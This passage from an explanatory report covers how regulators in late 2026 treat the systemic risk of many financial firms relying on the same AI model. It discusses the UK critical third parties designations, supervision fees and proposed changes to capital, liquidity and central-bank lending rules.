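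In November, the Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the three regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing these companies. A fee that only covers the cost of supervision isn't a Pigouvian tax, because it needn't rise with the harm that a supplier's failure would cause.

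Nagaraj and Lee wrote in August 2026 that no such regime had yet designated a company for supplying a general-purpose AI model to financial firms. They argue that a widely used model would meet the usual criteria, which are how important the service is, how hard it is to replace and how many firms rely on it.

Supervision can make a shared model less likely to fail, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms that fail with it. In the earlier example of 100 firms, halving the chance of failure would cut expected damage from 100 to 50, while using unrelated models would cut it to about 2. Official oversight might even attract more users to a supplier by making it look safer.

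### What regulators had done by late 2026

The next table lists the main measures and proposals. None of the measures in force requires a bank to hold more capital for using the same AI model as its rivals.

| Body | Measure or proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Surcharges on global banks and the countercyclical buffer | In force, but not based on AI use |
| Basel Committee | Principles for keeping banks running through disruptions | Published in 2021 |
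| FSB | Report on AI and financial stability | Published in 2024 |
| FSB | Common format for reporting operational incidents | Published in 2025 |
| EU | Oversight of critical technology suppliers under DORA | In force |
| Bank of England and two other UK regulators | Oversight of critical third parties | In force, with nine companies designated |
| ESRB's scientific advisers | Adjusted capital and liquidity rules, and a financial stake for AI providers | Proposed in December 2025 |

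Cecchetti and colleagues consider adjusting capital and liquidity rules the most pressing task, though they don't propose new percentages. They want capital requirements for operational risk to reflect the chance of more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks. Liquidity rules, which make banks hold assets they can quickly turn into cash, may have to allow for faster withdrawals.

Danielsson and Uthemann are more doubtful about the existing tools because they think oversight focused on capital, liquidity and conduct probably misses the systemic risks specific to AI. They suggest that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once prices fall by a set amount, since an AI-driven crisis could move faster than officials can decide. This commitment would remove AI traders' reason to sell ahead of a deeper fall. But it could also encourage firms to take more risk beforehand, which would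 strengthen the case for making them hold enough capital.
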